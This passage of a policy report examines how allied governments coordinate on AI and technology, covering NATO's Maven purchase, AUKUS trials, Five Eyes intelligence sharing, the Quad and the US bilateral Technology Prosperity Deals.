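A blockade of Taiwan might be more likely than an invasion, and the silicon shield would not keep the island's chip factories running during a blockade. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores less than two weeks' worth of natural gas. About a third of its gas has come from Qatar through the Strait of Hormuz. The strait's closure in 2026 also disrupted supplies of helium, which chip plants need for cooling. A coalition that wants to protect its chip supply could start by paying for more natural gas storage in Taiwan.

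### How Taiwan takes part

Taiwan's partners have found several ways to include it without recognising it as a state. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and to APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, as "Chinese Taipei". This is possible because both bodies admit economies that are not recognised states. But China also belongs to both and can obstruct new arrangements. When China hosted APEC's summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Taiwan's delegates depended on it for entry and facilities.

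Taiwan and the United States sign agreements through unofficial offices that perform most of the functions of embassies. They used these offices for the January and February trade texts and for a January 2026 joint statement on the Pax Silica declaration. The statement tied Taiwan to the initiative without making it a signatory. European governments could use their own offices in Taipei in the same way.

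Taiwan can also apply a coalition's rules without joining. It was never a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its export control list follows Wassenaar's, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the companies that Taiwanese exporters need a licence to supply. The coalition gets most of the practical benefit of Taiwanese membership this way, but Taiwan gets less, because a guest has no vote and may not see a plan until the members have approved it.

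A coalition could correct much of this by inviting agencies instead of states to its technical groups. Taiwan's customs and export licensing officials could then share warnings and help draft control lists under their agencies' names. Ministers would still meet without Taiwan, and some partners would object even to the technical meetings because they fear Chinese retaliation. But Taiwan's government licenses the export of most of the world's advanced chips, so those partners should have to explain how they would write chip controls without it.

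## Sharing military AI and intelligence

Access to allied technology and intelligence gives governments a reason to stay in a coalition that asks them to turn away Chinese customers. China can't easily offer Poland or Australia anything comparable. But AI makes this sharing harder, because a model built in one country may have to process images from a second and guide weapons that belong to a third.

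### One image, three allies

Suppose a Polish drone photographs what may be a missile launcher, a British model labels the image, and only a Dutch artillery unit is close enough to fire.

When a drone sends a picture to British software, it must also send the time, the location, the camera angle and the likely error in each, in a format the software can read. NATO publishes common formats in standardisation agreements, or STANAGs. If all 32 members used their own formats, the alliance could need 496 translation programs, one for each pair of countries, whereas a common format requires at most 32.

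The image then has to leave the Polish military network. Polish software attaches a label to it that gives the secrecy level and the countries that may see it. STANAG 4774 defines how to write these labels, and STANAG 4778 defines how to bind them to a file. A gateway reads the label and either passes the image to a shared network or blocks it. If someone in Warsaw has limited the image to Poland and the United States, the British model never receives it.

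For years, the allies' national contingents in Afghanistan worked on separate systems, and staff sometimes copied information by hand from one computer to another. In 2010 the allies began linking these systems into one Afghanistan Mission Network. NATO later used that experience to develop a general method for connecting members' networks in any operation.

Next, the model puts a box around the vehicle and labels it a launcher. The Dutch officer has to know how far to trust that label. Suppose the model recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 2% of other vehicles for launchers. If ten of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, it will flag nine or ten of them and about 20 other vehicles, so only about one alert in three is right. But suppose those rates come from tests in dry country, and in snow the model recognises 70% of launchers and mistakes 10% of other vehicles for them. It will then flag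 seven launchers and 99 other vehicles, and only about one alert in 15 is right. The officer sees the same box in both cases. Britain therefore has to share its test results and the test conditions, along with the original image so that a Dutch analyst can check the label.

The Dutch commander then applies Dutch law and Dutch rules on the use of force, which may be stricter than Britain's. Poland may also have set conditions on how others use its pictures. An air strike in Syria in 2017 shows why such conditions matter. A German reconnaissance jet photographed a school building near Raqqa, and shortly afterwards an American-led strike on the building killed dozens of civilians. German politicians had to explain their country's part in the strike, although Germany had not carried it out.

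If the Dutch fire and the "launcher" turns out to be a timber lorry, the British developers need the picture to correct their model. Poland owns the picture, so the three countries should agree beforehand whether Britain may keep it for training. They should settle the other questions beforehand too, because a launcher can drive away in minutes, leaving no time to consult three capitals.

Many current systems share too little data for allies to combine what their sensors detect. Link 16, NATO's secure data link, carries the positions of friendly forces and targets that a radar has identified, but not the raw echoes. According to ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal*, an analysis from a European think tank, raw data would have overwhelmed the computers of the 1990s. Each radar therefore discards echoes it can't identify, although several weak echoes together might reveal an aircraft. If each of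 three radars shows a false echo at a given point 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will do so only 0.1% of the time, so an echo on all three is much stronger evidence of an aircraft than an echo on one.

### NATO's strategy and principles

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021. It contains six principles of responsible use:

- **Lawfulness.** Forces use AI in line with national and international law.
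- **Responsibility and accountability.** Identifiable people answer for what a system does.
- **Explainability and traceability.** Reviewers can understand and check its methods and data.
- **Reliability.** Developers define what it is for and test it for that use.
- **Governability.** Operators can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.
- **Bias mitigation.** Developers and users take steps to reduce unfair or distorted results.

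The principles help with the Dutch officer's problem only if someone turns them into tests. NATO created a review board in 2022 to do this and asked it to develop a certification standard. The strategy has no penalty for members that ignore the principles, and each government decides what the principles require. Two allies could both claim to follow "governability" while one requires a person to approve every strike and the other requires only an off switch.

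The July 2024 revision reflected the arrival of generative AI. Allies added concerns about AI-made disinformation and called for closer links between their AI systems and an alliance-wide network for testing them. The network would draw on sites belonging to DIANA, NATO's accelerator for start-ups. DIANA, which began its first competitions in 2023, offers companies grants starting at €100,000, along with advice and access to test centres. It doesn't buy their products for the armed forces, so even companies that succeed in the programme may not find a customer.

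### Maven and the Ankara summit

NATO's main AI purchase is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It gathers many streams of data, including the results of automatic target recognition, and presents them to commanders on a map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that the US version has about 80,000 users, up from 20,000 in May 2025. The estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months.

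NATO completed its purchase of Palantir's Maven on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) by NCIA, the alliance's communications agency. NATO considered no other supplier, and the purchase took only six months, as Rozouvan reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. Nine member countries already used Maven.

NATO's Maven Smart System reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026, and the alliance's security board has cleared it for NATO's classified network, according to SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Staff at SHAPE, the headquarters of the command that runs NATO's operations, can use Maven with different AI models, including those of France's Mistral and America's Meta. The purchase covers only that command, and the 32 national armed forces buy their own systems.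 Officers at the headquarters are still working out what Maven is good for. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," Vice Admiral Morley told Janes.

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence, which commits them to "powerful AI models" and an interoperable "transatlantic warfighting cloud", meaning shared data centres that forces can reach from anywhere. The declaration does not specify which models. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* pointed out that Washington decides which allies may use the most cyber-capable American ones.

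They also endorsed a package to help new suppliers grow. The text, published during the summit (NATO, 2026), repeats a 2025 commitment to find, test and adopt new products "in general within 24 months", with a footnote allowing for exceptions. Two years is fast for a warship, but leading AI developers release new models several times a year, so a model that entered service on schedule would already be several generations old. Contracts that let forces replace the model without buying the whole system again would help more than a shorter deadline.

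| NATO project | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Maven at the operations command | In service, cleared for classified use |
| Maven at all subordinate headquarters | Further rollout planned |
| DIANA | Running |
| Test ranges and a catalogue of new products | Pilots |
| Adoption of new products within 24 months | Goal |
| Transatlantic warfighting cloud | In development |
| "Powerful AI models" | Adoption announced, no models named |

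### Dependence on American software

When one force buys Maven, its neighbours have more reason to buy it too, because forces that share the software can exchange data without translating it. In December 2025 Britain signed a three-year, £240.6 million agreement with Palantir. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement*, officials cited compatibility with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies. Poland followed with a contract for Maven in November 2026, according to *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts its value at $300 million. In July NATO DIANA (2026) chose ten companies for a challenge that uses Maven as its foundation.

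Germany, by contrast, has ruled out giving a company's staff access to its national database for now, which Thomas Daum, the head of its military's cyber defence, called "simply inconceivable at the moment", according to Euronews (2026). It is choosing among European products that should provide about 80% of what it needs within a year, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. France plans to have its own platform, Arcadia, ready for field use by mid-2027, and the Netherlands wants a European replacement for its Palantir software within two years. Whether 80% is enough for Germany depends on what is missing. Lacking some of Maven's planning tools would be inconvenient, but being unable to exchange targets with NATO headquarters would weaken the whole alliance.

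The case for European software starts from how the United States has already used its control over military software and intelligence. Britain and France gave Ukraine Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, but Ukraine initially couldn't fire them at targets inside Russia without Washington's approval because, as ECFR explains, their planning software and data fell under US arms-export rules. In March 2025 the United States also temporarily suspended intelligence for Ukraine. A government that depends on American software for every strike has to consider that a future president could do the same to it.

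Colonel Arnel David, who runs NATO's Maven team, says the alliance owns its version of Maven and keeps its data on NATO servers in NATO data centres (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). That would keep the data safe if relations broke down, but security updates, repairs and new features still come from Palantir.

ECFR proposes that all participating governments be able to read the source code of NATO's shared systems, and that an independent multinational body certify and distribute it. The model is Linux, a free operating system that many companies adapt but none controls. ECFR contrasts this with new American drone software, which is nominally open source although the US Air Force manages its updates. Two European manufacturers said they couldn't see substantial parts of its code. If Washington refuses the proposal, ECFR wants Europe, Canada and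 Ukraine to build their own system.

That would cost a great deal, and the United States has little reason to give up control of software that its companies paid to develop. Code that 32 governments can read is also easier for Russia to steal. The allies could get part of the benefit sooner by writing into their contracts the rights to export all their data in a standard format, to change models, and to keep running the system without the supplier. NATO could test whether it can run Maven independently by operating it for a month each year without Palantir's staff or American updates.

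### AUKUS and its second pillar

Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. Its first pillar will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Its second covers six areas of technology, one of which is AI and autonomy, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS advanced capabilities*. The three members already share secrets, so AUKUS should be the easiest place to test military AI jointly, and this work began quickly.

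| Trial | What the partners tested | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| England, April 2023 | Drones from all three countries searched for military vehicles as a group | Teams exchanged models and retrained them during flight |
| South Australia, late 2023 | Robotic ground vehicles under jamming and other attacks | Data on how well the vehicles coped |
| California, early 2024 | AI-equipped drones passed targets to a multinational force | The partners' systems worked together in real time |
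| Jervis Bay, Australia, late 2024 | About 30 uncrewed craft in the air, on the sea and under it | Partners shared sensor data, and Japan observed |
| Australia and Britain, July 2025 | Operators in Australia steered a British uncrewed submarine in British waters | Control worked from over 16,000 km away |

The first trial involved a working group of 70 people, and defence officials presented it as a world first, according to Brookes in *AUKUS Pillar II*. Its most useful result is the exchange of models, because it reverses the British step in the launcher example by letting countries share a model while keeping their images at home. But officials have published few numbers from any of the trials. Without false-alarm rates or a comparison with forces working separately, outsiders cannot tell whether joint AI worked better or was only shown to be possible.

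Export law was a serious obstacle at first. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) require a US licence to send weapons or their technical data abroad, which includes emailing a design to a colleague in Australia. From 1 September 2024 the United States exempted approved companies and agencies in the three countries, and Australia and Britain eased their own rules in return. The Australian government expected about 70% of the American arms exports that had needed an ITAR licence to become licence-free. But the exemption doesn't cover a list of especially sensitive technologies, which joint projects in advanced technology often need.

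In June 2025 the Pentagon began a review of AUKUS, mainly because of doubts that the United States could spare the submarines. The review lasted about six months and ended with a meeting at which ministers promised to move "full steam ahead", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting* (2025). During the review, companies deciding whether to invest in joint projects did not know whether the partnership would survive.

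AUKUS announced the first "signature project" of its second pillar only on 30 May 2026. The partners will develop equipment for uncrewed undersea vehicles and start delivering it in 2027, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). The choice makes sense, since all three navies need such vehicles and a small group can agree on one type of sensor or payload, but it is a modest result after almost five years. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs observes in *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* that the submarine programme has made more visible progress. In *AUKUS Turns Five* (2026), Edel calls the partnership "scaffolding" that must now prove it can bear weight. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, credits the pillar with useful machinery for experiments but would judge it by what it delivers.

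Britain and the United States have started their own AI and autonomy partnership. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) describes it as partly about protecting infrastructure. If the partnership takes on the same work as AUKUS, the same few specialists will have to attend both sets of meetings.

In 2024 the partners said they were considering Japan for some second-pillar projects, and later that they were also consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea. Australia still officially describes the partnership as having three members. Japan would bring excellent robotics and sensors, and in 2025 it introduced a security clearance system for people who handle sensitive economic information. But it doesn't have the ITAR exemption, so any project its engineers joined would need licences again. A new partner could start with a project that uses no excluded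 American technology, such as a common test for obstacle avoidance, while the governments negotiate an exemption.

### How the Five Eyes share intelligence

Britain and the United States agreed in 1946 to share almost all the foreign communications they intercepted, along with their translations and methods of breaking codes. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956. These five countries, known as the Five Eyes, share by default, while officials in most other partnerships need a reason to share. The country that supplied a report still controls it, so Canada can't give an Australian report to Germany without Australia's permission.

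A summary of secret reports can be shared only with countries allowed to see every report it draws on, and AI makes this rule harder to work with. Suppose an analyst asks an AI assistant to summarize three reports. All NATO members may see the first, the Five Eyes the second, and only Britain and the United States the third. The summary can go only to Britain and the United States, even if the third report contributed just one unimportant sentence. An assistant that reads thousands of reports would soon produce answers that almost nobody may read. To avoid this, agencies have to label individual paragraphs and let the assistant use only those the intended reader may see. A model trained on secret reports is harder to deal with, because it may repeat parts of them and nobody can easily remove one country's contribution.

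The five countries' cybersecurity agencies have also published advice on AI, often with agencies from other countries. These are the main documents:

| Date | Document | What it asks organisations to do |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | Build in security at every stage, from design to operation |
| January 2024 | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | Understand an AI system's risks and how it handles data before using it |
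| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Protect model weights, limit access, record use and check for tampering |
| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | Record where data came from and detect poisoned or altered data |
| December 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of AI in Operational Technology* | Keep people in charge of AI in power stations, factories and similar plants |
| May 2026 | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Adopt AI agents cautiously and secure them from design to operation |

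The last document is for organisations that build or run agents (AI systems that carry out tasks themselves), according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). All this advice is voluntary. It gives a small defence contractor in New Zealand the same checklist as one in the United States, which is useful when they work on the same project. But it doesn't create a joint team to investigate if a model is stolen, or oblige anyone to warn the partners about the theft.

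In May 2023 the Five Eyes agencies jointly published the technical traces of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had entered American infrastructure, so that companies in all five countries could look for it. That October the heads of their domestic security services appeared together in California to accuse China of stealing technology, including AI, and a year later the services issued joint security advice for start-ups. The agencies could respond to the theft of an AI model in the same way, by circulating the thieves' methods and a means of recognising the model if it appears elsewhere.

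However, companies may be the first to have evidence of AI-driven attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to automate much of an attack on about 30 organisations. Anthropic could see this because the attackers were its customers. If a warning system connects only intelligence agencies, they would learn of such an attack late, so AI developers need a way to report to all five countries at once.

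### Secrecy, national limits and money

Classification can keep intelligence even from close allies. During the Iraq war, British and Australian officers complained that Americans had marked reports as closed to foreigners although the reports drew partly on British and Australian intelligence. Officials tend to classify too much because they may be punished for releasing a secret but seldom for withholding something useful. Allies can partly avoid this problem by sending a model to each country, testing it there on secret images and sharing only the scores. The scores are also sensitive, since an enemy could benefit from learning that a model fails in snow, but far fewer people need to see them.

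Allies also disagree on what makes a cloud "sovereign", which delays purchases and makes systems harder to connect, according to RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025). One government may accept an American company's servers on its own soil, while another wants a local company to own them. The Atlantic Council suggests that allies process surveillance data together in the cloud, with each ally still owning its own data. This seems the most realistic option, because it doesn't require 32 governments to hand their intelligence to a central office.

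National limits on how shared intelligence may be used also divide the closest partners. In November 2025 news organisations reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean, because British officials thought American strikes on the boats were illegal. The US secretary of state disputed the report. AI would make such a limit harder to enforce, because even if Britain stops sending reports about boats, it can't easily withdraw what an American model has already learned from British images of them. A government that wants to enforce such limits should attach conditions to the use of its intelligence in training models as well as in strikes.

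Defence spending is very uneven across NATO. In 2025 the United States accounted for about $980 billion of the alliance's $1.6 trillion, and Poland spent about 4.5% of its GDP on defence while Spain spent about 2%. Countries with more drones and servers collect more images, so a shared model will work best on the terrain and equipment of the biggest spenders. Small countries can still contribute valuable data. Estonia, for example, could supply pictures of vehicles in snow, which the model in the example lacked.

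The spending gap is narrowing. European members and Canada have raised core defence investment by more than $139 billion since their 2025 summit, according to NATO (2026). But the Atlantic Council warns that without guidance the new money may go into old types of equipment and leave allied systems even more fragmented. Ministers could prevent some of this by refusing to pay for any sensor that can't export its data in a common format.

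### Where to begin a project

The three groupings suit different projects.

| | NATO | AUKUS Pillar II | Five Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 32 | 3 | 5 |
| Main advantage | Common formats, a shared network and Maven | Exemption from many US arms licences | Habit of sharing secrets by default |
| Main weakness | 32 sets of national rules | Few results so far | No member from the EU or Asia |
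| Good first project | A standard test report for military models | One model for undersea sensors | A warning system for stolen models |

AUKUS is the best place for allies to develop new military AI, because engineers can exchange designs with fewer licences and only three governments have to agree on how to use the result. Its undersea project already has a delivery date. The partners could add one AI task to that project, such as distinguishing submarines from whales by sound, and publish how often the shared model outperforms each country's own.

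NATO would be a good place to spread that model, though a poor place to develop it. A standard test report would need no new software, and its public part would need no secret data. It would cover the AI model's purpose, where its developers tested it, how often it missed a target or raised a false alarm, and which version they used. The review board that NATO set up in 2022 could write it, and members could then require it for purchases from either Palantir or a European rival.

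The Five Eyes should lead the work against model theft, since it depends on intercepted communications and trust between agencies. But the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are outside the group, and thieves looking for a way into the AI industry may well start with those countries' chip companies, ASML, TSMC or SK Hynix. The five members would need permission, agreed in advance, to pass warnings to those countries within hours.

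## Working through the Quad and bilateral agreements

Small groups of governments reach agreement more easily than large ones. If each government independently has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, two governments will agree on 90% of proposals, four on 81%, and 25 on about 28%. Two governments can also limit an agreement to areas where both are strong. Small groups can still be slow, however. The three AUKUS members are close allies, but they took almost five years to choose the first signature project under the pact's second pillar.

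The drawbacks of bilateral agreements are duplicated work and unequal bargaining. Ten countries would need 45 agreements to link every pair. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, has already taken on similar work on measuring AI with its British, Japanese and South Korean counterparts under three separate memoranda. The four could do much of that work once as a single group. A smaller country negotiating with the United States also has no partners to help it refuse a bad term.

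### What the Quad promised and delivered

The leaders of the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) first met by video in March 2021 and set up a working group on critical and emerging technology. That September they published principles under which technology should reflect democratic values and respect human rights, but they included no criteria for judging whether a company or government had complied.

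The Quad is badly suited to denying China chipmaking tools, because the Netherlands is not a member. It is better suited to cooperation on minerals, since Australia mines rare earths, Japan makes magnets from them, and the United States has money to lend.

| Project | Promise | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply, 2021 | Map capacity and find weak points | A new search for chokepoints, announced in October 2026 |
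| Open telecoms network in Palau, 2023 | First such network in the Pacific | Suppliers chosen in February 2026 |
| AI for farming, 2023 | Joint research | Over $6 million awarded to six projects |
| Critical Minerals Initiative, 2025 | Less reliance on one supplier | A framework, and $10 million from the United States for recycling |
| 6G standards, 2026 | Joint work on technical standards | Still a plan |
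| AI accelerator, 2026 | Over $85 million to widen access to AI | No published split between the four countries |

The Palau project uses Open RAN, a design that lets an operator combine radio equipment from several makers instead of buying a whole network from one supplier such as Huawei. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Factsheet* (2026) counts the selection of suppliers as progress, but reaching that stage took almost three years in a country of about 18,000 people.

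The record on chips is weaker. In 2024 the leaders announced a memorandum on handling chip shortages together. Jha (2026) reported in *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans (Ld)* that two years later their foreign ministers, meeting in Atlanta, launched an effort to identify chokepoints in chip and AI supply chains. This closely resembles the task the leaders set in 2021, so either officials never finished the first map or it led to nothing.

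Private investors in the Quad countries have their own forum, the Quad Investors Network. The Quantum Insider's *Australia, India, Japan and U.S. Announce Continued Support for Quad Investors Network* (2024) lists rare earth supply, quantum-resistant security and a start-up campus in Tokyo among the ventures the network backs. These could be useful, but investors' support for them would not show that the four governments can coordinate policy.

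### The minerals initiative

The Quad foreign ministers launched the Critical Minerals Initiative in July 2025 to reduce reliance on China. Free Malaysia Today's *US, Japan, India, Australia pledge mineral cooperation on China jitters* (2025) noted that they gave few details. The framework that followed in May 2026 promised "economic policy tools and coordinated investment", according to the South Asian Herald. The Australian factsheet named no mine, refinery or sum of money.

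In October the United States committed $10 million to facilities in India and Southeast Asia that recover minerals from discarded electronics and other waste. Japan's price guarantee to the Australian producer Lynas could cost 25 times as much in one bad year. Shalal (2026) reported in *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions* that the Quad ministers expressed "grave concerns" about export restrictions but did not name China.

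The Quad's export credit agencies, which lend to support trade, were due to meet in Tokyo on 18 November. A joint loan to one refinery, with a Japanese buyer and a guaranteed price, would do more for Japan than another framework.

### Two years without a leaders' summit

The four Quad leaders met in Delaware in September 2024 and did not meet again until 17 November 2026, in Manila. India was supposed to host the next summit in 2025, but in May 2026 the ministers still named no host or date, according to The Wire. At the time of the Manila meeting, Washington was also preparing for high-stakes talks with China, according to Open Magazine's *Trump announces 4 Quad initiatives in Manila* (2026).

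The *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) endorsed the "Super Intelligence Accelerator" that the ministers had announced in Atlanta. According to a footnote, "Super Intelligence" means artificial intelligence in Australia, India and Japan, so the four governments had not settled on one name for the technology. The accelerator is meant to fund access to AI and technical help across the Indo-Pacific. If it spent its entire $85 million on chips at $30,000 each, it could buy about 2,800, far fewer than the 105,000 newer Huawei chips at Horinger.

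The leaders' maritime plans were more concrete. They scheduled a joint exercise of their patrol aircraft for 2027 and welcomed new undersea cables. Analysts quoted in Business Standard's *Quad taking Indo-Pacific security more seriously now, say analysts* (2026) saw progress on security but mixed signals from Washington.

The ministers kept the group going in the meantime, with three meetings in 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *'Delivering results for people in Indo-Pacific'* (2026). ORF America's *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement* argues that the Quad now works more intensively on a narrower set of issues. That seems right for cables and maritime surveillance, but on AI the group has so far produced small research grants and a fund with few published details.

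### The Technology Prosperity Deals

The United States has preferred to deal with partners one at a time. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted bilateral agreements. When he signed the one with Japan in October 2025, he said, "We reject global governance of AI innovation" (McKenzie, 2025, *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*).

The United States calls these agreements Technology Prosperity Deals. It signed the first with Britain on 18 September 2025, then others with Japan and South Korea in late October and with Sweden in May 2026. None is legally binding or commits either side to spend anything.

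| | Britain | Japan | South Korea | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Joint flagship programmes and access to compute | Projects through named research agencies | Datasets prepared for AI | Possible joint research on AI for industry |
| Chips | Support for new AI hardware | Work on leading-edge chips | Enforcement of controls on compute | Advanced materials for chip supply chains |
| Standards | Measuring AI models | Measuring AI models, industry standards | Measuring AI models | Mainly telecoms |
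| Data centres | Joint work on building AI infrastructure | Exports of AI infrastructure | Fewer barriers to data hosting | No specific promise |
| Investment | Attracting private capital | No specific promise | In a separate memorandum | Export finance and investment screening |
| Follow-up | Ministers' working group and yearly review | None named | Working group, agreed later | Joint committee, no date |

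The deal with Britain is the most detailed on AI. The business group BritishAmerican Business counted 27 commitments across all subjects in *The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal*. But the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* says researchers would get computing time through "existing" review processes, so the deal would give them access to existing machines without promising more.

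A clause weakens the British deal by letting it take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a wider trade deal, while the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) took effect on signature. Britain's ministerial working group is due within six months of the deal taking effect, so that deadline doesn't start running if trade talks stall. According to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026), talks on the technology deal restarted in February 2026 after a suspension, but disputes over Britain's digital tax and online safety rules had left the deal only partly revived by October.

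Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure, but the memorandum does not oblige them to build anything. To judge whether the deal is working, ministers should therefore track the companies' construction separately from the research programmes.

South Korea's deal calls for more changes to its domestic policy. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) says the United States and South Korea will work to reduce burdens on technology companies and digital platforms, and remove barriers to new ways of hosting data. American cloud companies would probably gain most from these changes. The two governments later agreed to form a working group to carry out the deal, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech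 deal*.

Under a separate memorandum, South Korea is to invest $350 billion, nearly a fifth of its annual output, in the United States. The United States picks the projects, South Korea pays for them, and 90% of the returns go to the United States once a project breaks even, according to KEI's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026). The memorandum isn't a treaty either, but it is backed by the threat of tariffs. South Korea therefore has a strong reason to invest as promised, while the United States faces no comparable pressure to fund joint research.

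Sweden's agreement suits it better. Much of the AI section in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2026) deals with 5G, 6G and undersea cables, and the Swedish company Ericsson is one of Huawei's few large rivals in mobile networks. The memorandum also makes cooperation subject to current and future EU law, which protects Sweden from having to choose between Washington and Brussels. Other EU members could copy this provision.

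None of these deals is likely to produce quick results. Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department official, told McKenzie that new projects might need a full proposal and review on each side, so tangible results could take years.

### India, from iCET to TRUST

India's agreement with the United States began at a higher level, when the two countries' national security advisers launched the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) in January 2023. It covered AI, chips, defence, space and telecoms. Because the advisers ran it themselves, they could press export licensing officials and defence ministries as well as science agencies.

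iCET's research fund provided only $2 million for joint AI and quantum projects. The two governments also started a programme for defence start-ups. During Prime Minister Modi's visit to Washington that June, Micron announced a $2.75 billion plant in Gujarat to assemble and test memory chips. India's national and state governments offered to cover about 70% of the cost, which probably mattered more to Micron than iCET did.

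In February 2025 Trump and Modi replaced iCET with TRUST, short for Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology. They promised a roadmap by the end of the year for financing, powering and building large American-origin AI infrastructure in India. A tariff dispute then took up much of the year, and the deadline apparently passed without a published roadmap. The change of name also hindered the work, because officials had to rebuild a programme that was only two years old.

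### Partners or customers?

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. Under the program, companies form a consortium and propose a complete package of chips, servers, networking, data systems, models, security and applications for users such as hospitals. They also say which countries they want to sell to and what federal help they need. If officials choose the package, agencies such as the Export-Import Bank can support it with loans or guarantees. The companies must still obey export controls.

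Supporters can present this as a way to bind allies together. The British and Japanese memoranda include promises to promote both sides' AI exports, and the Swedish one mentions export finance to speed up adoption in other countries. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says its signatories will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". A package for Kenya might combine Nvidia chips, Korean memory, an Ericsson network and a British medical application. Each country would then earn money from the coalition that it would lose by leaving.

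The programme can also be read as turning allies into customers. Announcing the British deal, Kratsios said that the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack", according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025). A hospital that buys the whole package depends on American companies for repairs, updates and the model itself. This dependence is risky even for allies, because in June 2026 the US government briefly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models.

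The order's emphasis on American technology supports the second reading, but contracts could move the programme towards the first. A partner government should ask that its own firms supply part of each package and that buyers have the right to run another company's model on the same hardware.

### Agreements without the United States

Britain has started to look for a second partner. In June 2026 its business secretary, Peter Kyle, suggested that Britain and the EU explore a technology partnership like the one Britain has with the United States, according to *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026). By November there were proposals for a digital partnership covering AI and cybersecurity, which industry groups welcomed (Shepherd, 2026, *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*). The American deal is a poor model for a UK-EU agreement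 unless the new text includes its own funding and start date.

Britain already has a stronger agreement with the EU. Since 2024 it has taken part in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, under binding terms. It was expected to pay a combined total of almost €2.6 billion a year for Horizon and a satellite programme. Its researchers can compete for grants on almost the same terms as those in the EU. South Korea signed an agreement to join part of Horizon in July 2025, and Japan finished negotiating one that December. Such a programme has a budget and published deadlines, so scientists in Tokyo and Munich can plan a joint AI project around it.

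Japan and the EU also signed a memorandum on chips in 2023 that provides for warnings about supply problems. In early 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent on AI, under the name Sovereign Technology Alliance, to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. Washington can't suspend these agreements, but they can't replace Nvidia's chips, so they are more useful for research and for gaining some bargaining power than for building frontier models.

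### How to read a memorandum

Most of these documents list far more subjects than officials can pursue. Four clauses tell a reader more than the list does:

1. **Money.** Look for a sum, who pays it and whether a legislature has approved it. Horizon passes this test. The four Technology Prosperity Deals explicitly commit no funds, and the Quad's $85 million has no published split between the members.
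2. **Deadline.** Check the date from which the time runs. Britain's six months depend on a trade negotiation, and Japan's text has no deadline at all.
3. **Responsible office.** Find out who will do the work and whether they have staff. In 2025 the State Department closed the office that oversaw thousands of scientific agreements, McKenzie reported. Sweden's joint committee still needed members and a meeting schedule when the two sides signed.
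4. **Exit clause.** The British, Japanese and Swedish texts provide for 180 days' notice in most cases. That offers little protection when neither side has any obligations in the meantime, and the United States could suspend the British deal without leaving it. A promise to finish projects already under way, with the money set aside at the start, would protect researchers better than a longer notice period.

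## When the United States acts alone

An ally that uses American chips, cloud servers and models depends on the US government's restraint, because an export order overrides the companies' promises to their customers. If the United States stopped selling chips to Britain, British data centres could run for years on the chips they already have. If it ordered a developer to withdraw a model, British users would lose it within hours, because the model runs on the developer's servers. The US government could cut off American cloud services almost as easily.

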